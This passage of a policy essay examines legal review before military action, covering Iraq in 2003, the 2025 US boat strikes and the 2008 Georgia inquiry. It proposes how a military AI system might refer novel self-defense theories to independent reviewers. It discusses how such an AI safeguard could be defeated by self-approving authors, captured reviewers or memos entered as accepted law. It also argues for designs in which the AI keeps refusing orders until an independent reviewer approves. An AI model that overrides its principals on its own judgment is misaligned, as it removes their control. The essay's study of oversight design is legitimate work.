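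The dispute was over the word "consider". The United States held that the Council only had to meet, after which states could attack even if it decided nothing. American officials noted that France and Russia had tried and failed to make a further decision compulsory. But Goldsmith pointed out that on this reading the war could go ahead even if an overwhelming majority of the Council opposed it. British governments had also long maintained that only the Council could judge whether a breach was serious enough. The Americans thought each state could judge for itself, and Goldsmith knew of no other country that agreed.

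On March 7 he concluded that the safest course was to get another resolution. He accepted that "a reasonable case" could be made without one, but warned that a court might well disagree. He said that even the reasonable case needed hard evidence that Iraq had not cooperated, and that the UN weapons inspectors' views would be highly significant.

### How the advice hardened

Goldsmith was more doubtful at first. According to the Iraq Inquiry's *Advice on the Legal Basis for Military Action*, he told Blair's chief of staff in November 2002 that he was "not at all optimistic" about the legal position without a second resolution. He offered to advise at once, but when the government formally requested his advice in December, it told him not to answer immediately. In January he discussed the negotiations with Britain's ambassador to the UN, and in February he heard the American lawyers' arguments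 in Washington. By February 27 he was telling Blair's staff that a reasonable case existed.

After a meeting on March 11, Boyce and the head of the government's legal service each asked Goldsmith for a clear answer on whether the war would be lawful. Soldiers and civil servants feared they could be personally liable if it was not. On March 13 Goldsmith told his officials that the "better view" was that Britain could lawfully use force without another resolution. The next day his office told the Ministry of Defence that he was satisfied that using force would be lawful. On March 17 he gave Parliament a short written statement of the legal basis and told the Cabinet that the authority to use force had revived.

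Within a week, Lord Goldsmith went from calling a legal argument reasonable to calling it the better one. When the Inquiry asked him how, he replied that he had not found more legal arguments but had answered "a different question". On March 7 he had asked whether the government had a case that he would be content to argue in court with a reasonable prospect of success, the standard his predecessors had used for the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the Kosovo war in 1999. On March 13 he had to decide which side was right. He denied that the political consequences for the government had influenced him, and said he had thought the armed forces deserved a definite answer.

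His explanation may be honest, but it reveals a weakness in this kind of review. A lawyer can truthfully call a theory arguable while believing it is probably wrong. If an AI system's reviewer had to say only whether a reasonable case exists, almost any competently written theory would pass. The system's builders should therefore require in advance that the reviewer say whether a novel theory is the better view of the law and what the best argument against it is.

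The reviewer also needs an independent source of facts. Goldsmith had said that the legal case for war depended on whether Iraq had committed further breaches. On March 14 his office asked Blair, who wanted to go to war, to confirm that in his view it had. Blair's private secretary replied a day later that this was the prime minister's "unequivocal view", and Goldsmith accepted the answer. Neither letter mentioned the inspectors. The Inquiry found that Blair had neither requested nor received considered advice on the evidence, and it could not tell what specific grounds he had relied on.

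### The Foreign Office lawyers

The government's specialists in international law disagreed with the final advice. On January 24, 2003, the Foreign Office's chief lawyer, Michael Wood, warned the foreign secretary, Jack Straw, that using force without the Council's authority would be "the crime of aggression". Straw wrote back, "I note your advice, but I do not accept it." He argued that international law was uncertain and that no court would settle the question. Wood later told the Inquiry that the lack of a court should make a government more careful to obey the law.

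Straw had a point about the uncertainty. Wood's December request for Goldsmith's opinion set out two views of Resolution 1441, but Wood expressed no doubt in his January warning. Straw also argued that ministers answer for their decisions and that a departmental lawyer should not be able to bind them. The Iraq Inquiry nevertheless sided with Wood, whose advice matched what Goldsmith had said up to then. Goldsmith had also defended Wood at the time, reminding Straw that government lawyers must give the advice they believe is right. A minister who disagreed could ask for the attorney general's opinion, which would be final.

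Elizabeth Wilmshurst, Wood's deputy, told the Iraq Inquiry (2010) that all the Foreign Office lawyers who worked on the matter shared his view. She criticized Goldsmith for relying on British and American negotiators' accounts of private conversations with the French, without asking the French. She also thought a government planning to invade and occupy another country should take the safest legal course.

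Wilmshurst resigned on March 18. She wrote in her letter that she could not support advice that the war would be legitimate without a second resolution (Wilmshurst, 2005). The government at first refused requests to publish the letter, though it later told Parliament that her resignation was an honorable course (Lords Hansard, 2005). When the Foreign Office released the letter, officials removed a passage in which she wrote that Goldsmith had previously led its lawyers to believe he agreed with them, but Channel 4 News obtained the missing words.

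The British system recorded dissent well but made little use of it. The Cabinet never received the March 7 advice, which set out both sides. Several senior ministers had read it, but none asked at the decisive meeting why Goldsmith had changed his mind. The Inquiry concluded that he had not misled the Cabinet, but that ministers should have had written advice explaining the legal uncertainties and the risk of a challenge in court.

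Wilmshurst's strongest criticism was that the government asked for formal advice so late that it seemed to regard the law as "simply an impediment". By then large forces were in place, and a negative answer would have given Saddam Hussein a propaganda victory. Nearly four months passed between Resolution 1441 and the March 7 advice, so the government could easily have asked sooner. An AI system should refer a case to human reviewers when planning begins, before a refusal would mean withdrawing troops.

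### The legal case for the boat strikes

On July 25, 2025, President Trump issued a directive authorizing force against foreign criminal groups that the government had designated as terrorist organizations. On August 5, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the military to carry out lethal strikes on suspected drug boats, and the strikes began on September 2. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), which gives legal opinions to the president and federal agencies, issued its memo three days later. Judge Paul Engelmayer sets out these dates in *Opinion & Order* (Engelmayer, 2026), a ruling in a lawsuit over the memo's release.

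The OLC may have given advice earlier by other means, but no finished opinion existed when the first people died. The government had time to get one, because Hegseth signed his order four weeks before the first strike and the directive was even older.

Trump's report to Congress in September relied on self-defense and the unwilling or unable doctrine. The OLC memo is still secret, but officials and members of Congress have described parts of it:

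- The United States is in an armed conflict with drug cartels, as members of Congress who have seen the memo explain in Truthout's *Trump Judicial Nominee at Center of GOP Drama*.
- The drugs are lawful military targets because selling them brings the cartels revenue, two sources told The Intercept (2025).
- The cartels pose an imminent threat to Americans, according to a CNN report that Latin Times summarized.

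Officials also told The Intercept that the OLC meant the opinion to protect service members from prosecution.

The administration has publicly defended the campaign as self-defense and as protection of vital national interests. A spokeswoman told reporters that the strikes were "in the collective self-defense of other nations" that had suffered from drug trafficking and cartel violence, and the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the government was on "firm legal ground". The Daily Beast reported both statements and added that legal scholars and lawmakers from both parties considered the strikes unlawful.

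A detector of novel theories should have referred this argument to human reviewers. Earlier governments had claimed imminence, collective self-defense and a right to strike armed groups abroad. The claim of an armed attack was unusual, because the supposed attackers were smuggling a product to people who wanted to buy it. The theory about cargo does not establish an armed attack, since it comes from the rules on how to fight a war and is relevant only if an armed conflict already exists.

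### Military lawyers' objections

In February 2025, months before the campaign, Hegseth fired the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. Defense One reports that he told reporters he was removing "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander in chief".

In August the senior lawyer at US Southern Command, which runs military operations in Latin America, warned that the planned strikes could amount to extrajudicial killings and expose the people who carried them out to legal action. According to The Independent, NBC News based its account on six sources, several of whom identified him as Marine Colonel Paul Meagher. The OLC overruled him, according to passages of NBC's report quoted in Raw Story's *Trump DOJ overrules lawyer who warned boat strikes could 'legally expose' military*. Commanders usually follow their senior lawyer's advice in such operations, though higher officials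 may overrule it.

Meagher was not alone. International law specialists in the office of the Pentagon's general counsel were also concerned, sources told CNN, whose report KVIA carried. But Pentagon lawyers cannot overrule an OLC opinion, and three serving military lawyers told CNN that many colleagues were reluctant to dissent openly. One said: "No JAG is trying to rock the boat or get noticed." (JAG, for judge advocate general, is the usual name for a military lawyer.)

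Parnell denied that any Pentagon lawyer who knew about the strikes had raised concerns. The reports of objections are more convincing than this denial, because two news organizations heard compatible accounts from several people. But no written objection has become public, so nobody outside the government can check exactly what Meagher said or how the OLC answered him.

The dismissals may not have caused the later reluctance to speak, since an OLC opinion would have bound these lawyers anyway. But a military lawyer who had heard Hegseth's explanation could reasonably fear that objecting would end his career. Two former government lawyers, one military and one civilian, wrote in Just Security that the strikes appeared to show a historic collapse in Defense Department lawyers' independence and in respect for their advice.

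### The memo's later history

The campaign continued on the basis of the memo. By the end of September 2026, the armed forces had carried out 70 strikes and killed at least 234 people, according to Common Dreams' *Federal Judge Rejects Trump's Rationale for Hiding Memo*. The American Civil Liberties Union and two other plaintiffs have sued for the memo's release.

On September 30 Engelmayer ruled that the memo had become the Pentagon's "working law" for the campaign, according to *Judge orders Trump DOJ to produce boat strikes memo* (Klasfeld, 2026). He rejected two of the government's reasons for secrecy. He asked who had seen the memo so that he could decide on a third, the privilege that protects advice to the president. The government objected, and on October 27 he called its arguments "baseless". He was still considering the privilege late in the year, when CBS News' *Justice Department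 withholds memo on Qatari-donated Air Force One, invoking presidential privilege* reported on a similar dispute.

The lawsuit concerns only whether the public may read the memo, and Engelmayer has not ruled on whether the strikes are legal.

Trump has since nominated T. Elliot Gaiser, who heads the OLC and signed the memo, to a federal judgeship in Texas. On November 18 a Republican senator blocked a committee vote on him for reasons unrelated to the strikes. The same day an advocacy group asked for an investigation into whether Gaiser had failed to exercise independent judgment. The nomination shows that the president can reward, as well as dismiss, the lawyer who reviews his actions, though it does not prove that anyone wrote an opinion to please him.

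The administration was more open about another operation. On January 3, 2026, American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and within weeks the government published a heavily redacted OLC opinion that had approved the raid in advance. The opinion mainly concerned the president's powers under US law. The lawyers wrote that they had been "told to assume" that up to 200 armed guards might protect Maduro. They concluded that the raid would not need Congress's approval, relying on assurances that the government had no plan for an occupation or a sustained war. AP's *Trump administration lawyers blessed US operation to remove Maduro from power* (2026) quotes both passages. An analysis in Just Security objects that the OLC, unlike in its earlier opinions, deferred heavily to the president on both facts and law.

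Goldsmith similarly accepted Blair's word that Iraq was in breach. Access to secret intelligence is the best reason to use a national adviser, but in both capitals the lawyers took crucial facts from the officials they were advising.

### The two systems compared

| Question | London, 2003 | Washington, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and can dismiss the adviser? | The prime minister chooses the attorney general, who is also a politician in the government | The president nominates the head of the OLC, the Senate confirms him, and the president can dismiss him |
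| Does the government record dissent? | Yes, in Wood's memos and Wilmshurst's letter | Unknown; the public accounts come from anonymous sources, and the Pentagon denies them |
| Does it publish the advice? | A short statement before the war, and the full text two years later | No; some members of Congress have read the memo |
| Must a second lawyer agree? | No; the attorney general's opinion prevails | No; the OLC's opinion prevails |

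London handled dissent and publication better than Washington did. Its lawyers disagreed in writing, the foreign secretary answered, and the attorney general defended their right to object. Wood kept his post after contradicting his minister. In Washington, the defense secretary had fired senior lawyers because he saw them as obstacles, and the public has not seen the reasoning behind more than a year of strikes.

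As the last row shows, a single office in both systems could overrule every other lawyer, and nobody outside the government had to agree before military action began. Goldsmith did consult an outside scholar, Christopher Greenwood, who shared his view, but only on March 13, after reaching his own conclusion. His office then asked Greenwood to help write the arguments for that conclusion.

Wilmshurst saw an advantage in having a politician as attorney general, who can argue with colleagues as an equal. She remembered an earlier attorney general, Patrick Mayhew, having "many a happy argument" with Margaret Thatcher before the 1991 Gulf War. This may work with a confident attorney general and a prime minister who tolerates argument, but a safeguard for an AI system should not depend on the personalities of the people involved.

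### When the author reviews the theory

Suppose that in August 2025 the Pentagon had used an AI system that refused unlawful strikes and referred novel theories to the government's most senior lawyers. When ordered to sink drug boats, the system would have failed to find the legal theory in its corpus and sent it to the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC). The OLC, which was writing the legal case for the strikes, would have replied that they were lawful. The system would then have proceeded and logged the theory as approved by a human reviewer, although the OLC had only repeated its own opinion and nobody had checked it.

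Probability theory can show how much an approval is worth:

odds after approval = odds before × (chance of approving a sound theory ÷ chance of approving an unsound one)

In an example with invented numbers, a novel theory is as likely to be sound as unsound, so the odds that it is sound are 1 to 1. An independent lawyer approves 90 percent of sound theories and 30 percent of unsound ones. The lawyer's approval therefore multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3, which raises the probability that the theory is sound to 75 percent. The theory's author approves it whether it is sound or not, so the author's approval multiplies the odds by 1 and leaves the probability at 50 percent.

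Real authors sometimes change their minds, so the true figure may be slightly better. They are also the best people to explain what a theory means. A sensible procedure would let them submit their reasoning and answer questions but leave the decision to somebody else.

If the Pentagon added the OLC memo to the system's corpus as accepted law, the detector would match the theory perfectly to the memo and never send it to a reviewer. The builder can prevent this by entering the memo only as "asserted", as with Rubinstein's memorandum on the Iran war.

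People can fall into this circle as easily as software can. The University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that Hegseth and the administration have avoided accountability for the boat strikes by pointing to the legal advice behind them. The officials cite the approval of lawyers who rely on what the officials tell them. *This OLC Opinion Is 'Bullshit'* (Maurer, 2026) attributes the problem to lawyers who want to "get to yes" and so care less about whether their reasoning is true.

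### A reviewer outside the chain

The simplest remedy is to bar anyone who helped write a theory from answering the referral. The system could enforce part of this rule by requiring every legal argument to name its authors and rejecting answers from them or anyone who reports to them.

The Washington case shows why this is not enough. The OLC memo bound the Pentagon's international lawyers even though, as far as is publicly known, they did not write it. If the system had referred the question to them, they might have had to reply that the strikes were lawful under the executive branch's interpretation. The reviewer must therefore be free to disagree with the author, and the AI has to keep refusing until the reviewer approves.

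A stronger rule would require two lawyers to agree, for example the government's chief legal adviser and the senior lawyer of the command that would carry out the order. With the invented figures above, approval by two independent lawyers would raise the probability that a theory is sound to 90 percent. If the second lawyer followed the first, the probability would remain at 75 percent. However, two independent lawyers would both approve only 81 percent of sound theories, so a state might have to forgo a lawful defense or carry it out without the AI.

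In London, this rule would have stopped an AI system from helping with the invasion if Wood had been the second lawyer and kept to his view. In Washington, it would have held up the boat strikes if Meagher's objections were as NBC reported. Straw's complaint about unelected lawyers would then be stronger. The best answer is that the lawyers would control only what the AI does, while ministers could still give the order to people and take responsibility for it. That answer weakens as armed forces become less able to act without AI.

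A government might also dismiss the second lawyer and appoint a more agreeable one. A fixed term would help, as would a duty to tell the legislature why a reviewer left. If the post became vacant during a referral, the system should continue to refuse. But the government could change these rules, and American presidents claim broad power to remove executive officials, so these protections might not stop a determined government.

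The reviewer should be named before any dispute begins. In 2003 Straw noted that lawyers for the American, Dutch and Australian governments thought Resolution 1441 was sufficient. Franklin Berman, Wood's predecessor, told the Iraq Inquiry that chaos would follow if ministers could "shop around" for the most convenient legal view. An AI system that accepted approval from any qualified lawyer would invite people to shop around in the same way.

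Showing the advice to legislators is a useful but weaker safeguard. Some members of Congress read the OLC memo, criticized its reasoning and called for its publication, but the strikes continued. Legislators need to see the dissenting opinion along with the approval, early enough to act, and they need enough votes. After the Maduro raid, Senate Republicans voted down an attempt to limit further attacks on Venezuela.

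Secrecy hinders outside review less than governments suggest. In late 2025, Just Security published a group of experts' model of the advice that a military lawyer should have given before the first boat strike. The experts wrote as though the strikes had not yet happened but otherwise used real, public facts. This shows that outsiders can do much of the legal analysis without classified material, although these experts had about two months and knew how the campaign had developed. Where a theory depends on secret facts, intelligence officials could certify them separately and record any doubts, so that the lawyer would not have to take the word of the leader who wants to act.

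Governments could also ask an ally's lawyers to review a new theory. These lawyers are better reviewers than whoever proposed the theory, provided that the ally does not plan to join the fighting. Goldsmith, who did not work for the White House, rejected its doctrine of pre-emptive self-defense in a few sentences. But on Resolution 1441, where his own government wanted the same war, a visit to Washington helped to change his mind.

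## Independent panels: the inquiry into the 2008 war in Georgia

An independent panel is a reviewing body whose members are outside the control of the state using force. Such panels have rarely judged self-defense claims. One of the fullest examples came after the war of August 2008 between Georgia and Russia, too late to prevent it. The European Union sent a group of outsiders to find out what had happened and whether either side had acted lawfully. Both governments said they had been defending themselves.

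The fighting began over South Ossetia, which had broken away from Georgia in the early 1990s and had had Russian peacekeepers since 1992. On the night of August 7, Georgian artillery shelled the region's main town, Tskhinvali. Russian forces stopped the Georgian advance and then pushed deep into the rest of the country. Abkhazia, another breakaway region, seized a valley that Georgia still held. The two sides agreed to a ceasefire on August 12. About 850 people died, and more than 100,000 fled their homes.

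### How the mission worked

On December 2, 2008, EU governments created a fact-finding mission and appointed the Swiss diplomat Heidi Tagliavini to lead it. They asked her to investigate the origins and course of the conflict, including under international law. She chose the staff and methods and had sole control over the content of the report. She writes in the first volume of IIFFMCG's *Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on the Conflict in Georgia* (2009) that no side ever tried to interfere with this independence. (The initials are those of the mission's full name.)

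Tagliavini ran the inquiry with two colleagues and a small support staff. Nineteen experts wrote contributions, including six lawyers and five retired or serving officers. A six-member advisory board reviewed the work. Three of its members had been foreign or defense ministers, one had led the International Committee of the Red Cross, another had led the UN's peacekeeping department, and the sixth was Germany's coordinator for cooperation with the United States. All the experts and advisers came from EU countries or Switzerland, so none were Georgian or Russian.

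The team visited Moscow within a week of its creation and Tbilisi, the Georgian capital, a week later. It returned to both several times and also went to South Ossetia and Abkhazia. It sent all four sides questionnaires about the military, legal, humanitarian and political aspects of the war, and published their replies unaltered. The sides left some questions unanswered, but Tagliavini was surprised by how much they cooperated.

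The mission saw no intelligence reports or satellite images from intelligence sources. It arrived months after the fighting, so it relied heavily on evidence that human rights groups and international organizations had already collected. Tagliavini stressed that she was not running a court and that her evidence was good enough for fact-finding but not for a trial.

The EU published the report on September 30, 2009. The mission had taken about ten months to judge a war that lasted five days.

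### Georgia's claims

Georgia said it had ordered the offensive to protect civilians, end the firing on its villages and peacekeepers, and stop Russian troops entering South Ossetia through a mountain tunnel. IIFFMCG's legal experts accepted part of this justification. South Ossetian militia had been attacking Georgian villages, police and peacekeepers since the start of August. The experts considered this serious enough to be an armed attack, so Georgian troops on the spot could lawfully shoot back.

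The offensive, however, involved at least 10,000 troops and a night of shelling, with rocket launchers that cannot be aimed precisely at targets in a town. The experts found this out of proportion to the only permissible aim, stopping the attacks on the villages. They also noted that a Georgian general had said on television that the purpose was to restore "constitutional order". He later withdrew the remark, and President Mikheil Saakashvili contradicted it.

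The two volumes differ slightly on necessity. In the first, the mission says the shelling was neither necessary nor proportionate. The experts' chapter in the second accepts that some military response was arguably necessary, because the peacekeeping system had broken down, and rejects the offensive only as disproportionate. The difference did not change the result, but it could affect how a system uses the report as a precedent, so a corpus should contain both passages.

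The mission could not verify that a large Russian force had invaded before the offensive or was about to when it began. It therefore did not have to decide whether a state may strike first against an imminent attack. It rejected the use of force against an "abstract" threat, such as another country's accumulation of weapons, because allowing it would let each government decide for itself when it was in danger. The experts admitted that new evidence might still show that Russian soldiers had arrived earlier.

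### Russia's claims

Russia's best argument was that Georgia had attacked Russian peacekeepers. The experts held that an attack on the peacekeepers' base could count as an armed attack on Russia, even though the base was in Georgia. But they could not confirm that Georgia had attacked the base first. Russia told the Security Council that more than ten peacekeepers had died, and later told the mission that the first attacks had killed two and wounded five.

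If Georgia did attack the peacekeepers' base, Russia could lawfully defend it. But defending the base did not justify bombing the upper Kodori Valley in Abkhazia or sending warships to the Georgian coast, since neither had any connection with the peacekeepers' safety. Within a few days, the Russian campaign had gone beyond defense, and Georgian troops who resisted it were themselves acting in lawful self-defense. Russia's response became unlawful while the same conflict was still going on, which is hard to reconcile with Rubinstein's continuing-conflict theory.

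Russia also claimed to be protecting its own citizens. Many governments had made this claim before, but Russia had only recently given most of these people citizenship. A 2002 law made it easier to become a Russian citizen, thousands of people in the breakaway regions applied, and by 2008 the vast majority of residents there had Russian passports. The experts found no general right to use force to protect nationals abroad, and at most a tolerance for brief rescue operations. They added that most of the new citizens had no genuine link to Russia, and that it was "abusive" for Russia to cite a need for protection that its own policy had created. A novelty detector that checked only whether states had ever used force to protect nationals would have missed the unusual part of this argument.

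Finally, Russia said that it had helped South Ossetia repel aggression at South Ossetia's request. The experts answered with an unusual argument of their own. Governments may generally use force against rebels on their own territory, but the experts held that Georgia had accepted the ban on force toward South Ossetia in agreements from 1992, 1994 and 1996. South Ossetia could therefore defend itself, although it was not a state. But it could not call on Russia for help, because a party fighting to secede has no right to invite foreign troops and because outside intervention would escalate the conflict.

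The table separates the law from the facts, as the mission's reasoning generally does.

| Claim | Could it justify force in law? | Did the facts support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia was answering attacks on its villages | Yes | Only for the replies on the spot |
| Georgia was stopping a Russian invasion | Yes, if one had begun; undecided if one was imminent | Not enough evidence |
| Russia was defending its peacekeepers | Yes | Attack unconfirmed; most of the campaign went too far |
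| Russia was protecting its citizens | Not as a separate ground | Most were not Russian nationals under international law, and the campaign was no mere rescue |
| Russia was defending South Ossetia at its request | No | There was a request, but the response was disproportionate |

The last two claims failed on the law alone. Intelligence about what happened on August 7 could not have changed that, so a panel could have rejected both before the war.

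### How governments and scholars received the report

Tagliavini presented the report only as a set of objective findings, according to RFE/RL. Each government emphasized what suited it. Russia said the mission had clearly answered who started the war, while Georgia said it had proved that Russia had long prepared for war.

In *The Still-Topical Tagliavini Report*, the journalist and Caucasus specialist de Waal (2015) called the inquiry a bold and mostly successful attempt to deal with recent history. He thought it was still useful six years later, when the crisis in Ukraine was leading people to rewrite that history.

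International lawyers were more critical of some of the reasoning. Christian Henderson and James Green, who later studied the Article 51 letters, questioned in 2010 whether the rules on starting a war apply to a territory that is not a state. *The Tagliavini Report Revisited* (Lott, 2012) reexamined the findings on Russia's intervention. An independent reviewer can evidently produce a novel theory too, so the corpus should record that the panel accepted the theory without implying that states did.

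Russia used similar arguments again despite the report. *The Use of Force in the Protection of Nationals* (2024) examines Russia's claims that it was protecting its citizens in Georgia and Ukraine, and emphasizes that the operations went beyond that purpose. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it sent the Security Council a speech by President Vladimir Putin as its justification. Putin invoked Article 51 and new treaties of assistance with two breakaway regions that Russia had recognized as states three days earlier. A system with the 2009 findings in its corpus could have matched this argument to the South Ossetian claim and identified Russia's recognition of the regions as the new element.

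### Buchanan and Keohane's review before and after

The Georgia mission could only look back. The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane wanted review to begin before a war. Buchanan and Keohane (2004), in *The Preventive Use of Force*, dealt with attacks meant to forestall a danger that is not yet imminent. Current law gives states no right to make such attacks on their own authority, so this was a proposal for new rules. It works roughly as follows:

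1. A government that wants to use preventive force presents its case and evidence to the Security Council. It agrees beforehand to a later review and to the penalties that may follow.
2. The Council decides. If it fails to act, the government may be able to take the case to a coalition of democratic states, which works under the same conditions.
3. After the attack, an impartial body investigates whether the danger was real and whether the attackers kept to what they had promised.
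4. If the attack was unjustified, those who carried it out compensate the victims. If the review supports the attackers, the states that opposed them may have to share the costs.

The fourth step is meant to make governments honest on both sides of the vote. Suppose, using invented figures, that a government would owe $100 billion in compensation for a wrongful attack. If it is 90 percent sure that the enemy has a hidden weapon, its expected penalty is 0.1 × $100 billion = $10 billion. If it is only 50 percent sure and is exaggerating in public, its expected penalty is $50 billion. The penalty therefore discourages a government that is bluffing more than one with good evidence.

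Iraq would have been an easy case for the third step, since inspectors found no stockpiles of banned weapons after the invasion. The fourth step would have been harder, because nobody could have forced the United States to pay. Banta (2018) criticizes such schemes but counts this one among the most sophisticated proposals for preventive war.

For an AI system, the most useful part is the agreement made in advance, in which a government could promise to give investigators the system's records, the evidence it received and the human reviewer's answer. The penalties would have to fall on the government or its officials, because fining software would have no effect.

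### McMahan's court for soldiers

The philosopher Jeff McMahan has proposed an international court that would rule on whether wars are just, partly to guide the people whom governments order to fight them. He argues in *Killing in War* (2009) that soldiers on the unjust side do wrong by fighting, even if they follow every rule about how to fight. This is a heavy burden for a young recruit who has no access to intelligence and hears mainly the government's version. With a court's ruling, the recruit would no longer have to rely on the government's account or guess, and would have a much better defense for refusing to fight.

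An AI system that refuses unlawful force is in a similar position. It receives an order with a legal argument attached, cannot check most of the facts, and depends on information from those who gave the order, so it too needs an authority to consult. McMahan's court is more like a human reviewer who receives the system's referrals than the Georgia mission is, because the court would tell those who carry out orders what to do.

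McMahan's court would judge justice, while the system in this case applies existing law, and the two judgments can differ. Many people thought NATO's 1999 war over Kosovo was just, although the Security Council had not authorized it. A panel for AI would have to say whether it was judging justice or legality.

Mistakes would also have different effects. If the court wrongly called a war unjust, some soldiers would refuse to fight, but others would fight anyway because they disagreed with the ruling or had never heard of it. A thousand copies of the same AI would all refuse at once. They would also all act on a mistaken approval, whereas some soldiers might resist it. The case for a careful panel and a way to appeal is therefore stronger for AI than for soldiers.

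### Dutch advisers and diplomats in New York

Less ambitious bodies already exist. The Netherlands gave political but not military support to the invasion of Iraq. In 2009 its government appointed a committee under Willibrord Davids, a former president of the Dutch Supreme Court, to examine that decision. In January 2010 the committee concluded that the UN resolutions had not authorized the invasion. It rejected the argument that Goldsmith had adopted in London, but did so almost seven years after the invasion, too late to affect the Dutch decision to support it.

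The Dutch government then created a post for an external adviser on international law, so the foreign minister could get a second opinion from a professor outside the ministry. The Netherlands also has a standing committee, made up mostly of academics, that advises the government and parliament on international law. In 2004 the committee took part in a study of pre-emptive force that examined the theory in general, not only its use in one war.

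Neither the adviser nor the committee can stop a military operation. They are useful because they exist before a crisis, so a government does not have to look for a suitable lawyer under pressure or get the chance to pick a friendly one. An AI system could already accept such an adviser's answer to a question it referred, if the government allowed it.

Just Security reports that the legal advisers of Security Council members usually discuss new Article 51 letters informally, but that the discussion may go no further. The same article suggests guidelines on what the letters should contain and how the Council should respond. It also suggests asking the ICJ for an advisory opinion on the scope of Article 51.

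In *Article 51's Reporting Requirement as a Space for Legal Argument and Factfulness*, the Leiden law professor van den Herik (2019) goes further and proposes a routine Council debate whenever a state invokes self-defense. A new UN body would collect the letters, and panels of experts would gather evidence and possibly give a preliminary opinion on each claim. She also argues that the more exceptional a government's claim is, the more fully it should explain itself, for example when it strikes before an attack. That rule is sensible for referrals too, since a reviewer has no record to rely on when a theory is novel.

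Her model is the UN's sanctions system, which shows that the Council sometimes accepts independent advice. People on the sanctions list for al-Qaida and the Islamic State can ask an ombudsperson to review their case. If the ombudsperson recommends removing a name, the removal takes effect unless all fifteen members of the sanctions committee reject it or the matter goes to the full Council. A panel for AI could use a similar rule, so that its refusal would stand unless nearly everyone entitled to overrule it agreed to.

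### Secrecy, capture and consent

Governments will object first that they cannot show secret intelligence to outsiders. The sanctions system partly answers this objection by encouraging states to supply a statement of reasons that can be made public. Van den Herik notes that Britain and the EU have turned to open sources to support their own listings. Expert panels have also used commercial satellite images and social media. Public sources may not be enough, though, when the evidence that an attack is about to start comes from a single intercepted call.

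If some panel members need security clearances, whoever grants the clearances can choose the reviewers. A government that dislikes a candidate could deny her a clearance by declaring her untrustworthy. One remedy is to let the government reject only two or three names from a long list and require it to fill every place within a fixed time.

Rival states can also take control of a panel. In 2018 the United States accused Russia of suppressing parts of an expert report on North Korea sanctions, and in March 2024 Russia used its veto to end that panel's mandate. This is strong evidence against giving the Security Council control over reviewers' appointments or budgets. The Georgia mission avoided the problem because a single organization that was not a party to the war paid for it and left the content to Tagliavini. Even so, a Russian official could reasonably ask why every expert came from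 the EU or Switzerland. A panel that reviews several countries' claims would need members from more regions, but nobody should sit on a case that involves their own government.

Consent is harder to secure. Georgia and Russia both cooperated with Tagliavini, perhaps because each hoped to win the argument, but they could have refused. Buchanan and Keohane later explored arrangements that states would accept before a crisis, in *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*. A government could likewise connect its AI to a panel in peacetime and promise a year's notice before disconnecting it.

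History suggests such a promise would be weak. The United States had accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction on terms that let it withdraw with six months' notice. In April 1984, just before Nicaragua sued, it tried to exclude the case immediately. The Court held it to the notice period. The United States then stopped taking part, and later vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance with the judgment.

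The United States, Russia and China are therefore unlikely to let a foreign panel block their military AI. The Pentagon would not accept restrictions even from Anthropic, and its officials would object much more to a panel in Geneva that could stop a strike.

Smaller countries are more promising candidates. The Netherlands already asks outsiders for legal advice and usually fights in coalitions, where it may have weeks to decide whether to join. If several allies used the same panel, a large partner would have a reason to seek the panel's approval even if it connected no system of its own. A major power might also accept a panel of its own retired judges, with long terms and no role in planning the war. Such a panel would be less independent than the Georgia mission but more independent than the lawyers who wrote the theory.

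### What a standing panel could decide in hours or days

Tagliavini's team spent much of its ten months setting up, traveling and reconstructing events. A standing panel would already have its members, clearances and secure lines. Suppose it has nine members, any three of whom may answer a referral, and each has a 70 percent chance of being reachable within an hour. If those chances are independent, at least three members will be reachable more than 99 percent of the time. If the rules required all nine, the panel could answer within an hour only 4 percent of the time. A night-time alert or a cyber attack could make many members unreachable at once, so the real figure for three would be lower.

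Within hours, such a panel could decide whether a government's self-defense theory would be lawful if the government's facts were true. On August 7, 2008, it could have told Georgia that troops near the villages could lawfully return fire, but that firing rockets at Tskhinvali through the night would not be a lawful response to the shelling. The panel would have needed only Georgia's account of the attacks and its plan for the offensive, and would not have had to determine who fired first.

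Given a few days, the panel could question intelligence officers, ask whether talks or a smaller operation might work, and hear a lawyer argue against the government. A review like this would suit most decisions to join a coalition or begin a long campaign.

A panel would still be unable to establish some facts. The mission could not determine in ten months who started the skirmishes before the offensive. Early claims can also be badly wrong. Russian officials first said that Georgian forces had killed about 2,000 civilians in South Ossetia, then later reduced the number to 162. A panel that relied on the first figure might have taken the allegation of genocide seriously, although the mission found no basis for it.

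A quick ruling should therefore list its factual assumptions and expire after a fixed period, perhaps 48 hours, unless the panel renews it. The AI would stop if an assumption proved false or if the operation grew beyond the plan the panel had seen. In the Georgian war, any approval for Russia to defend its peacekeepers should have lapsed long before Russian troops reached the port of Poti.

### Ruling on theories before any crisis

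A panel can consider many questions before an emergency. Russia had been handing out passports in the breakaway regions for six years before the war. At any time in those years, a panel could have considered, without any secret information, whether a state may give citizenship to another country's residents and then use force to protect them. Its answer would have been in the corpus when the shelling began.

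Experts have already written general rulings of this kind, though these bind no one. Van den Herik cites examples including the Chatham House principles of 2005 and recommendations produced at Leiden in 2010 with the Dutch foreign ministry's support. The Leiden group held, for example, that a state acting before an attack should publicly explain the threat as fully as it can, because "the facts do not speak for themselves". A panel could start with texts like these, invite governments to object, and publish its reasons and any dissents.

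Each advance ruling should state one narrow proposition, its conditions and the points left undecided. The ICJ's opinion on nuclear weapons shows the risk of asking broad questions. The General Assembly asked in December 1994 whether the threat or use of such weapons was ever permitted, and the Court answered in July 1996. It could not decide whether a state may use them in extreme self-defense, when its survival is at stake. The judges split seven to seven on that part of the opinion, which passed on the president's casting vote. A military AI given this answer would still have no guidance in the case that matters most.

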